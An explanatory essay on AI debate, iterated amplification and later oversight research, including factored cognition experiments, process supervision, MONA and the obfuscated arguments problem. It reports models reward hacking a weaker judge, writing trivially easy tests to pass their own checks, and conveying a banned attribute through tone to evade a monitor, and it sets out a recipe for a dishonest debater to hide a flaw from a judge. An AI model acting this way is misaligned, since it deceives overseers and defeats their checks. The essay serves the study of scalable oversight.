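# How ideas from AI debate and iterated amplification shaped other alignment research

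## Debate, iterated amplification and what counts as an idea passed on

Iterated amplification and AI debate are two proposals for training AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. Work on this problem is now called scalable oversight. Researchers at OpenAI published both proposals in 2018, and Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both papers. Terms, problems and designs from the papers appear in many other parts of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. It is harder to say how much of that research they actually influenced.

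### When the supervisor cannot judge the work

Training an AI system requires a signal of how well it is doing. In Go, the rules provide that signal. For most useful work, a person provides it by demonstrating the task or rating the result, and sometimes a second AI model does the rating. Training strengthens whatever earns a good rating, so this approach fails when the rater cannot tell good work from bad.

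Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured such a breakdown at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems and had a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judge each solution. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The trainee started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Its reward was essentially the share of eight judge votes in its favor. Accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at about 73% and then fell, while the reward kept climbing. The model was now producing wrong solutions that the judge tended to accept. This is a case of reward hacking, which means earning high reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task. The researchers could detect the fall in accuracy only because they had an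 answer key, which they kept out of the training.

A supervisor can also fail for lack of time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts laws or contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. An expert could check every clause, but doing so for every training example would be far too expensive.

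### One round of iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. A planner's direct judgment may be far from the best one, and waiting to see how a built system performs takes ten years per data point. But the planner can break the question into parts.

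The planner gets several copies of the current model, X, and writes subquestions, such as which design serves passengers better, what each would cost, and what might go wrong. A copy of X answers each one. The planner reads the answers and combines them, deciding how much a faster journey is worth in money or disruption. This joint system of planner and copies is the amplification. In the next step, distillation, X trains on the joint system's questions and final answers until it can give such answers alone. The improved X then replaces the old copies, and the planner starts again with better assistants. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the imitation version as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), which is a human answering questions with access to M.

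At first X answers at random, so the person ignores it and X learns only what the person can do unaided. X then learns to answer harder questions, as one of the paper's toy tasks shows. The task takes a fixed shuffle σ of 64 items and asks where item x lands after k shuffles, written σᵏ(x). The overseer can look up the result of a single shuffle and knows that shuffling 2k times is the same as shuffling k times twice, or σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). Look-ups alone are enough for two or three shuffles. Once X has learned those, the overseer can work out four to seven by calling X twice and adding a look-up for odd numbers. Further rounds of distillation extend the range to 8–15, then 16–31, then 32–63, and the overseer never has to do anything harder than one doubling.

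On this task and four others, X learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of demonstrations of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples, though X used about twice the computation per question. A hand-written program played the overseer in every experiment, so the results don't show whether people can split real problems. OpenAI's 2018 announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, described the idea as "in its very early stages".

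The loop resembles the one used to train the Go program AlphaGo Zero, as the researcher Ajeya Cotra explained in *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. In AlphaGo Zero, a search that consults a neural network many times finds better moves than the network does alone, and the network then learns to predict the search's choices. Go has a score, but in amplification the only standard for a good answer comes from how the person splits questions and combines answers. Cotra therefore listed conditions that the scheme seems to need. Neither amplification nor distillation may introduce aims that the overseer does not share. At least some people must also be able to work their way up to any problem, given enough time and assistants, which is a strong condition.

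### One game of debate

In amplification, copies of a model cooperate with a person, whereas *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both systems see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same one. They take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then picks the winner, following an instruction such as to favour whichever system said the most useful true thing.

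"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would pick Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, she resigns. If she had switched to Hawaii on her second turn, she would have lost at once, because Bali was already a good enough objection to Alaska and the rules treat a change of argument as an admission of defeat.

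The ban on switching keeps the game short. A full case for one destination is an enormous tree of considerations, objections and replies, but the judge sees only one path through it. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players, explained on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP that one debater knows the whole tree and the other searches it for a leaf with a flaw. If a capable opponent picks the path and the leaf at the end is sound, the judge has some reason to trust the parts nobody looked at, but the judge learns very little if the opponent is lazy or weak. Barnes therefore put less weight on any one transcript than on the training signal from many debates. Two copies of a model debate repeatedly and are rewarded for winning, and the hope is that correct answers are the easiest to defend. After training, the model can answer the question without a debate.

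Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question, and their own test of it was small. They trained an image classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six random pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole image then took turns choosing which pixels to reveal to the classifier, which acted as judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and the honest debater won 88.9% of games. This fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a false digit in advance and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit. The test shows an advantage for honesty when debaters can choose misleading evidence but cannot invent it. The result may not carry over to debates in sentences, where debaters can make false statements.

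### Why the PSPACE result needed unlimited debaters

The more influential support for the claim came from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, in which the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, however hard that proof is to find. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can take values that make the whole formula true. A computer can check proposed values quickly, though finding them may take a very long time. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer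 can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm H. H can answer the questions in P by itself. If an AI system proposes a solution x to a question q and H checks it, the two can answer the questions in NP, because the answer is yes whenever H accepts some x. If an opponent can then reply with y, the question becomes whether there is an x that H accepts for every y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). This form covers still harder problems. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play answers every question in PSPACE. The proof is two lines long because a textbook theorem already describes PSPACE by alternating formulas of this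 kind.

Counting primes shows how debate can let a weak judge settle a hard question. Alice states how many primes there are below 2ⁿ and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and her opponent Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat the process until, after about n rounds, one number is left. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and test that number for primality.

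Alice, however, had to know the count. The range holds 2ⁿ numbers, and the best method that Irving and colleagues could cite takes roughly 2ⁿᐟ² steps, which is too many for large n. Bob needs comparable computing power to know which half to attack. The theorem assumes optimal play, which can require searching exponentially many continuations, so the result holds only for debaters who can do that search. Irving and colleagues acknowledged this. They allowed the models arbitrary computing power, limited only the judge, and called the whole argument an analogy. Theorists still state the condition. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), for example, attributes the result to "unbounded debaters and polynomial-time judges". Brown-Cohen and colleagues reworked the theory partly because real debaters have limited computing power. Even if a winning strategy exists, debaters still have to learn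 it. Lechner and colleagues object that most of the theory analyses a game between debaters who already know how the judge decides, although debate is supposed to be a training method.

A debate should guarantee two properties, which take their names from the theory of proofs. Completeness means that the judge accepts a correct claim when it is defended honestly, and soundness means that the judge rejects an incorrect claim however it is defended. Both are necessary, since a judge could achieve perfect completeness by accepting everything or perfect soundness by rejecting everything. Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantify the two properties with probabilities c, which is above one half, and s, which is below it. If the claim is true and Alice defends it honestly, the judge must accept it with probability at least c, whatever Bob argues. If the claim is false and Bob attacks it honestly, the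 judge must accept it with probability at most s, whatever Alice argues. Any fixed gap between c and s is enough, because repeating the debate and taking a majority vote widens it. For example, three independent debates move c from 2/3 to about 0.74 and s from 1/3 to about 0.26.

### Three grades of evidence for influence

Neither method became a standard way to train deployed models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) reported no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such oversight protocols in production, and the debate training that Google DeepMind published in August 2026 was a research experiment. If the two proposals mattered beyond their own programmes, it was through spillover, where an idea from one research programme changes what people in another do.

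Evidence that these ideas influenced other research comes in three grades, the weakest of which is borrowed vocabulary. Bodkin and colleagues cite the amplification paper when they introduce scalable oversight, then propose that independent auditors question human researchers about their own projects, much as in a thesis defence. Their scheme doesn't give subquestions to copies of a model or use distillation, and the proposal would be the same without the citation.

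Work on a problem that earlier research posed is better evidence of influence. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) builds a formal model of the kind of debate that Irving and colleagues introduced in 2018. Lechner and colleagues start from the same game and prove that in some cases debaters who cooperate can learn what adversarial ones cannot. This still counts as influence because they took up the original question, even though they rejected part of the answer.

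The strongest grade is a changed design, where researchers make a choice and say that they would not otherwise have made it. Such explicit statements are rare. Irving and colleagues come close when they write that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification", but Christiano and Amodei worked on both, so the idea hardly spread beyond the same group. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also come close, because they designed new rules after finding that the 2018 framework could require an honest debater to simulate an exponential number of steps. But they also credit earlier work on interactive proofs for the inspiration, and Irving is an author of both debate papers. Their work is therefore progress within the debate programme rather than spillover into other research.

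Citations alone establish only that a paper borrowed vocabulary, because a reference list doesn't show how each source was used. The Google DeepMind experiment cites both 2018 papers. The debate paper supplied the game that Kenton and colleagues trained their model to play, while the amplification paper appears only in a list of oversight proposals that could be evaluated by similar means. A citation count would treat the two as equal. Counts can also miss influence, since researchers pass on ideas in conversation and take them to new employers without writing them down. Establishing more than shared vocabulary requires reading what later researchers built and their reasons for building it that way. Even those stated reasons may be unreliable, because researchers may credit earlier work out of courtesy or misremember what influenced them.

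## Splitting problems into parts: what the factored cognition experiments found

Amplification and debate both assume that people can break a hard question into pieces small enough to handle separately. The nonprofit Ought tested this assumption, under the name factored cognition, in experiments with human volunteers. The hypothesis is that people or models can solve complex thinking tasks by repeatedly splitting them into self-contained parts, each of which someone can solve without knowing what the larger task is. For example, a person could solve one piece of a physics problem without knowing that it has anything to do with physics.

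Amplification explicitly assumes that questions can be split into parts. If a question can't be split, extra copies of the model help little, and the next model has nothing better to imitate. In debate, the debaters do the splitting, and the verdict is useful only if the judge can assess the end of one line of argument without seeing the rest of the tree of arguments. The 2018 amplification experiments did not settle whether questions can be split this way, because their overseer was a program rather than a person.

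### Ten minutes per programmer

From September to November 2018, Ought had volunteers solve programming puzzles in relay. The puzzles came from the website Project Euler and required both a mathematical insight and working code. One puzzle was to find the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player had ten minutes to leave notes in a shared document and code in an editor. A second player, who had not seen this work before, took over for the next ten minutes, and so on until someone computed the right answer.

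According to Ought, 98 people signed up and took 281 turns on 40 puzzles, working for about 47 hours. They solved four puzzles, but each puzzle got an average of only seven turns, or 70 minutes. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Fifteen puzzles got fewer than five turns, so many chains stopped before a competent programmer would have finished alone.

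In the longest chain, 41 players spent almost seven hours on a single puzzle and probably failed because of one wrong line of code. Each newcomer had ten minutes, which was enough time to read the notes but not to recheck the program. Elsewhere, players spent their whole turn reading a ten-page document. Players did best when a predecessor had left a task that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. According to the hypothesis, solvers need such tasks, but strangers under time pressure seldom produced them in the relay.

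Ought described these experiments as "not aimed at providing substantial evidence for or against" factored cognition. Some players could not have solved the puzzles in any amount of time, so a failure might reflect the players' lack of skill rather than a flaw in splitting up problems. The rules also limited each person's time but left the strategy open, so nobody was required to split the puzzles into parts.

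In a parallel set of sessions that more closely resembled amplification, groups of seven to ten people answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, by building trees of subquestions. In most sessions each person had 90 seconds per subquestion. A question that takes one reader five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split up, roughly twelve times as long. Ought thought that participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time, and called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". The extra time matters less for amplification than it would for a company, since copies of a model may cost little to run, but amplification still requires that splitting up the questions works at all.

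### Judging one step of an argument

In 2019 Ought moved from splitting the work itself to splitting the job of checking an expert's work, which is closer to debate. In January 2020 it published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, a study of claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The claim had to be clearly true or clearly false, and the expert had to be at least 90% confident which it was. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert picked quotations to undermine the argument. Unlike the judge in an ordinary debate, who reads the whole exchange, participants saw only one step of the argument, without the full review or the other steps. They estimated how likely that step's claim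 was to be true.

Each argument came in three versions. At depth 0, participants saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the expert added subclaims linking the quotations to the claim, and these arguments averaged about four steps. At least four people judged each step, and the researchers accepted a claim only if every step passed.

The depth-0 version served as a baseline, and it came out at chance. The median participant gave true and false claims alike a 50% probability, and when participants had to choose, they guessed right on 20 of 51 claims. Any success at greater depth therefore had to come from the arguments and not from what people already believed about films. The researchers then chose the best pass mark for each depth, aiming to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true:

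| Version | Correct verdicts | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0: claim alone | 28 of 51 (55%) | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Depth 1: claim and quotations | 33 of 51 (65%) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Depth 2: subclaims added | 34 of 49 (69%) | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

Rejecting every claim would have scored about 51%, so the gain is real but modest, and it comes almost entirely from true claims that the bare version could not recognise. Even at depth 2, the method rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. The comparison between depths 1 and 2 matters most for factored cognition, because the scheme relies on bigger trees doing better, but the two differ by only one correct verdict. Some depth-2 judges also had more text to work with, up to 600 characters rather than 400, so Ought declined to say that depth 2 beat depth 1.

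The figures also make the method look better than it is, because the researchers chose the pass marks after seeing the data. For the depth-2 result in the table, a step passed only if nearly every judge gave it more than 23%. When the researchers instead used the median judge's estimate and a pass mark of 75%, accuracy fell to 55%. The results varied this much because participants disagreed widely about the same step. Participants also tended to believe what they read, and the average estimate for most steps was above 50% even when the claim was false. Ought's own staff wrote the claims and arguments, and were told to pick claims that suited a depth-2 argument.

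The individual mistakes are more informative about splitting than the accuracy figures. At a middling pass mark, nine false claims passed. One was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", but meant immature people in their twenties. Clues to their real age were scattered across the review, which could be up to 5,000 characters long, and the second expert could not fit them into a 200-character rebuttal. In eight of the nine cases, judges also failed to notice that part of the claim had no supporting evidence.

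Ought concluded that judging arguments step by step can separate some valid arguments from invalid ones, and that the method was brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. The team expected deeper trees and freer rebuttals to help, but its data don't yet show that they do.

### The objection from ordinary companies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the relay's outcome was predictable because companies already have strong financial reasons to divide thinking among their employees, and in his view they do it badly. For example, a contract written by a business owner who knows what a deal should achieve and a lawyer who knows contract law is usually worse than one written by an owner who also knows the law, because neither can tell the other everything they need to know. The same problem arises between a product designer and a programmer. Assembly lines and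 markets show that some problems split well, but amplification needs nearly all problems to do so, since one subproblem that doesn't can ruin the final answer.

Wentworth blamed selection rather than bad motives, since he thought most people in bureaucracies are honestly trying to help. In a tree of workers, an answer moves up a level when the person above finds it convincing. If the tree is enormous, the answers that reach the top may be the most convincing ones, which are not necessarily true.

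People more hopeful about amplification replied that a firm is a poor model for it. Employees have aims of their own, while copies of a model trained for one task might not. A firm must also teach its procedures to each new employee, but once a model learns an elaborate way of dividing work, all its copies can use it. They also argued that a few dozen volunteers cannot test amplification at scale. If every copy can ask two subquestions, a hundred rounds approximate a tree with 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or about 10³⁰. At least one of these defenders had written, before anyone played, that a relay on a hard puzzle would probably fail, and did not see this as a reason to give up on amplification.

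The point about size does weaken the relay as evidence against factored cognition. But it also leaves the hypothesis with very little evidence in its favour, since experiments too small to refute a claim about huge trees are also too small to support it. Wentworth observed that organisations mostly get clumsier as they grow, and we would need a separate reason to expect that trend to reverse at 10³⁰ workers. The film reviews are more direct evidence than either side's analogy. The judges had no departmental politics to distract them, and context still got lost between the parts. A deeper tree might have carried the scattered clues as separate subclaims, but nobody showed that it would. Debate experiments later exposed a different weakness, which is that a long argument can contain a flaw neither debater can locate.

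### Rewarding steps instead of results

By 2022 Ought had turned the hypothesis into advice about training. Its post *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* distinguishes trusting a system because it has a record of good results from trusting it because we understand how its parts work together. Nobody had launched a telescope like the James Webb before, but engineers expected it to unfold correctly because they understood how its parts worked together. Process supervision rewards the steps of reasoning instead of only the final result. Ought preferred it because the results of some tasks, such as long-range policy, arrive too late or too rarely to train on, and because a system trained on results will eventually find ways to make them look good.

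The post calls factored cognition the "fundamental problem" for such systems, because someone must first break a long task into short ones that a person can demonstrate or judge. It also thanks Christiano for discussions. Amplification therefore clearly influenced the post, but this hardly counts as spillover into other research, since Ought had been working on amplification's central assumption since 2018.

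The idea reached DeepMind within months. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school arithmetic problems. One version of the model learned only from whether its final answers were right, and another learned to imitate solutions written by people. The two gave wrong answers about equally often, 23.5% and 22.3% of the time. But when the answer was right, the first version had made a mistake in its working 19.8% of the time, against 11.4% for the second. For example, one solution stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer.

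A second finding complicates the case for process supervision. The team trained a reward model (a model that scores solutions) on final answers alone. Yet its scores agreed with human labels of individual steps 85% of the time, and with the final-answer labels only 77%. Training on these scores removed most of the extra mistakes in the working. In arithmetic, a model trained to judge results seems able to learn to judge steps passably well. Uesato and colleagues expected this to fail where bad behaviour helps the result, as when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting satisfaction.

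"Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback" credits Ought's post with the distinction between process and outcome, and mentions amplification and debate as ways to help people understand steps well enough to supervise them. This is the middle grade of evidence, where a paper takes over a problem from earlier research. It is weaker evidence of spillover than it looks, because the two groups were already in contact. Irving, the first author of the debate paper, was on the team, and Ought's post thanks Jonathan Uesato for discussions and comments on a draft. Uesato had also co-written a 2020 paper on keeping feedback independent of outcomes, so ideas were moving in both directions.

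OpenAI then tried step-by-step feedback on a much larger scale. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. A reward model built on GPT-4 was trained to predict these labels, and it scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct. When it chose the best of many solutions, it chose a correct one on 78.2% of test problems. On recent science and mathematics exams it did so 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. Those two models had been trained on different data, so the team ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, and training on step labels again gave better results.

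An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by choosing a safer method. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes the tax for process supervision as negative, at least in mathematics, because the safer method was also more accurate. That gave developers a reason to adopt it whatever they thought about safety. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gain to more precise feedback, since labels on each step show a model where a solution went wrong and not only that the final answer was wrong.

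The evidence of influence is weaker here. The OpenAI team built on the DeepMind study, cited Ought once, for the argument that rewarding steps is safer, and cited neither the amplification paper nor the debate paper. It also dropped the restriction that defines factored cognition. Labellers read each solution from the beginning and knew the correct final answer, whereas Ought's judges saw only a single step. The success of step labels therefore doesn't show that people can judge a part without seeing the whole. OpenAI adopted the advice to judge steps, but it had a reason to do so that didn't come from amplification.

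### Approval that looks ahead

Good step labels still leave a loophole if training adds up the rewards across steps. A model can take an early step that looks harmless and collect an undeserved reward for it later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to close it. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model in state s learns to choose the action a that maximises

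r(s, a) + expected future rewards,

where r is the immediate reward. MONA replaces the second term:

r(s, a) + A(s, a).

Here A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what actually happens. The model can still learn to carry out long plans, but training only favours plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer in advance, so the model gets no reward for setting up a trick for later.

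The Google DeepMind team tried this on a Gemini model that wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded partly for passing its own tests. Ordinary training led the model to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass them. When trained with MONA, the model earned less reward but did better on hidden tests.

In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's even when the figures were identical. The model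 trained with MONA did not. But it did when the researchers calculated approval by having a frozen model finish the task and scoring the decision, so the protection depends on the overseer judging by foresight alone, without using the outcome.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that looks up the expected test answers. It would also make it hard for a system to learn a brilliant move that no overseer can appreciate beforehand, like the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. They advised against using MONA to train the systems of early 2025 and proposed it for much more capable ones.

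Process supervision's influence on MONA is well documented. The team took step-level rewards from the DeepMind and OpenAI studies, explained why it wanted to keep outcomes out of them, and thanked Uesato for conversations on the subject. This comes close to the strongest grade, a changed design with stated reasons. There is less evidence that amplification and debate influenced MONA, since the paper's reference list includes neither 2018 paper nor Ought's post. For the idea of approval, the paper cites "approval-directed agents", a proposal Christiano published in 2014. It seems more likely that MONA and amplification both grew out of Christiano's earlier thinking than that MONA grew out of amplification.

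### Step rewards in 2025 and 2026

The scorer has been the main problem in later work on step rewards. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing step scorers typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, the benchmarks that the DeepMind and OpenAI studies used. Models simply prompted to criticise a solution step by step did better. *VeriGate* (2026) adds that a model trained directly on learned step scores can raise its reward by exploiting the scorer's errors, without reasoning any better. Ought had hoped that supervising the process would prevent this kind of gaming, but it seems to do so only while the judge of each step is reliable, and learned scorers often aren't.

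*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when an AI agent acts over many steps, it is rarely obvious whether a single action was correct, so designers estimate the action's value from how the task turned out. This lets outcomes affect the step rewards again, which MONA's designers advise against and which brought back the hidden signal in their loan experiment. The paper proposes replacing the learned scorer with automatic checks, each derived from the declared inputs and outputs of one component of a program. Each check needs only its own part of the work, much as Ought's judges did, though this similarity doesn't show that one led to the other.

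Both 2026 papers credit step-level feedback to the DeepMind and OpenAI studies. Two papers are too few to show how common this attribution is, but they illustrate how an idea's origin can become hard to trace. A reader who follows these credits reaches Ought's post two steps back, and finds the amplification and debate papers only through the DeepMind study.

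## The obfuscated arguments problem

A debate can settle a large question by following one path through it, but only if the debater opposing a false argument can steer that path to the flaw. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described how a dishonest debater can prevent this with an "obfuscated argument", a long argument for a false conclusion in which some step must be wrong but neither debater knows which. Barnes and Christiano had by then spent more than a year on debates between people and had found rules against most other ways of cheating.

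### Physics questions and lay judges

Human debaters stood in for AI systems that know more than their judge. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compared the problem to hiring a physicist and paying for answers that look good to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers. Rules that rewarded the physicist for honesty might also work for a model.

The team, then at OpenAI, ran its first debates in the second half of 2019. It took questions from the book *Thinking Physics*, which need careful thought but little mathematics. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. It set the target this high because it wanted honesty to have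 more than a small statistical edge.

In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text. These debates didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The team used each failure to revise the rules. In August 2020, *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited outsiders to try to break the rules and offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters. To ensure that judges were attentive but not experts, the team required them to answer five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

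### Repairs that held

In free-text debates, the liar could ignore a question, pretend to misunderstand it or change the subject. Structured rounds fixed this. Each debater made a few short claims and objected to the other's, and the next round covered only one disputed claim. The last round was about a very narrow claim, and whoever won it won the debate.

But short claims are often ambiguous. In one debate about an iceberg containing air, the dishonest debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice and air together or only the ice. The ice alone displaces more water once it sinks, but water spills only if the total displacement rises. The dishonest debater could switch between these meanings depending on which claim the opponent attacked.

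The remedy was cross-examination. A copy of each debater is saved whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since been attacked. If the copies answer consistently, the opponent attacks whichever claim is false under that meaning. If their answers differ, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

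For example, suppose a liar says that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". The second claim is true only if the range includes 5, but then the liar has counted 5 twice, since it is also in the lower half. A saved copy of the liar has to say whether the range includes 5, and either answer exposes a mistake. Human debaters can't be copied, so the team had them go back and replay a debate when an answer surprised the opponent. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

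The debate rules also had to be changed to discourage debaters from exaggerating probabilities. If the honest debater correctly gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest one says 99.99%, a judge who rewards whoever came closer to the outcome will favour the dishonest debater 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore used a proper scoring rule, under which debaters do best on average by giving their real estimates. With a logarithmic rule, exaggerating in this example gains about 0.02 points when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, an average loss of nearly 0.09.

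The rules also deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing what the next round would be about. Barnes told Filan that an honest debater can earn this back by reaching a flaw, while a dishonest debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing points without finding one. The penalty works because debaters usually know where the mistake is, but in an obfuscated argument they don't.

### A flaw that neither side can find

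Barnes and Christiano defined the problem through two situations that look almost the same to a judge. In the dishonest one, both debaters know that the conclusion is false. A few flawed steps make the argument invalid, but it is so large that a simple search is unlikely to find any of them, and neither debater knows where they are. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

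In the honest situation, both debaters know the conclusion is true. The argument is again very large, and even a few flaws could ruin it. The liar says there are such flaws but they are too hard to find. The two situations are indistinguishable only if the honest debater also cannot convince the judge that the liar would have found a flaw if there were one.

Barnes had encountered an early case of the problem in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes squirts water farther. She believed that without friction they must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, seemed to imply that one pipe would squirt farther, and she could not say where that argument went wrong. A judge might well have preferred the perpetual motion argument, but debate is meant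 to spare judges from weighing whole arguments against each other.

### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that are extremely hard to find. A fast test can show that the number is not prime without finding its factors. Barnes and Christiano imagined a debate about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself.

The honest debater reports that test T finds the number composite, and gives a proof in two steps that T can be trusted:

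1. Lemma L is true.
2. If L is true, T is always correct when it identifies a number as composite.

The dishonest debater picks a number X such that a factor seems about as likely to be below it as above it, and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one of the liar's claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. Someone who could always tell could factor the number by splitting the range repeatedly, at most about 2,000 times. The liar can likewise claim that the honest proof contains a wrong step that is too hard to find.

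If both debaters keep dividing their claims into smaller ones, each argument ends in a statement that one side calls correct and the other calls probably correct. That statement is always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one, where it is wrong only if the path reaches a factor. The judge can tell the two arguments apart only by checking a large share of the steps. If that much checking is feasible, the debate is unnecessary, because the debaters could write out their whole proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them.

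Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat a real debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that finding a mistake in the primality proof is much easier than factoring the number. The liar's failure to find a mistake would then be evidence for the proof, while the honest debater's failure to find a factor would mean little. Judges could also learn to reject arguments that depend on a known hard problem.

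### A recipe for hiding the flaw

The researchers were more worried by the physics arguments. As far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They published argument trees for three of them, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in any of the trees without reading every node, and the first few branches didn't indicate which half of the tree contained it.

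The recipe for an obfuscated argument starts with the answer the liar has to defend. The liar looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The subclaim must sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The liar argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then repeats the process for each of these two claims. After many rounds, the liar is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make a false conclusion easy to defend.

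Formal logic shows why the flaw gets harder to find. To defend a false statement F, choose a statement A that neither debater can settle and that is 50% likely to be true. Claim both A and A ⇒ F, where the arrow means "implies". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. Exactly one is wrong, and nobody knows which. To defend A, choose another uncertain statement B and claim

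B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A.

Doing the same for A ⇒ F with a third statement, C, gives four claims. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every further round doubles the number of claims without adding another false one, so after ten rounds there is one false claim among 1,024.

The evidence that people can do this reliably is limited. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown it by experiment. They had written a number of these arguments and found them convincing on inspection, but had not systematically asked other experts to find the flaws. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) made stronger claims in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, writing that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the earlier experiments and that debates probably drift towards it in some settings. The pipes debate supports the first claim, but the second is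 a guess about training, and the 2020 study didn't train any models.

### Why spot checks are not enough

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and a judge checks 20 at random. The judge has a 2% chance of finding the flaw and would need to check 500 steps for an even chance. If 100 steps are wrong, the judge's 20 checks find at least one flaw about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). Spot checks therefore work for arguments that remain valid unless many steps fail, but work badly when a single wrong step makes the argument invalid.

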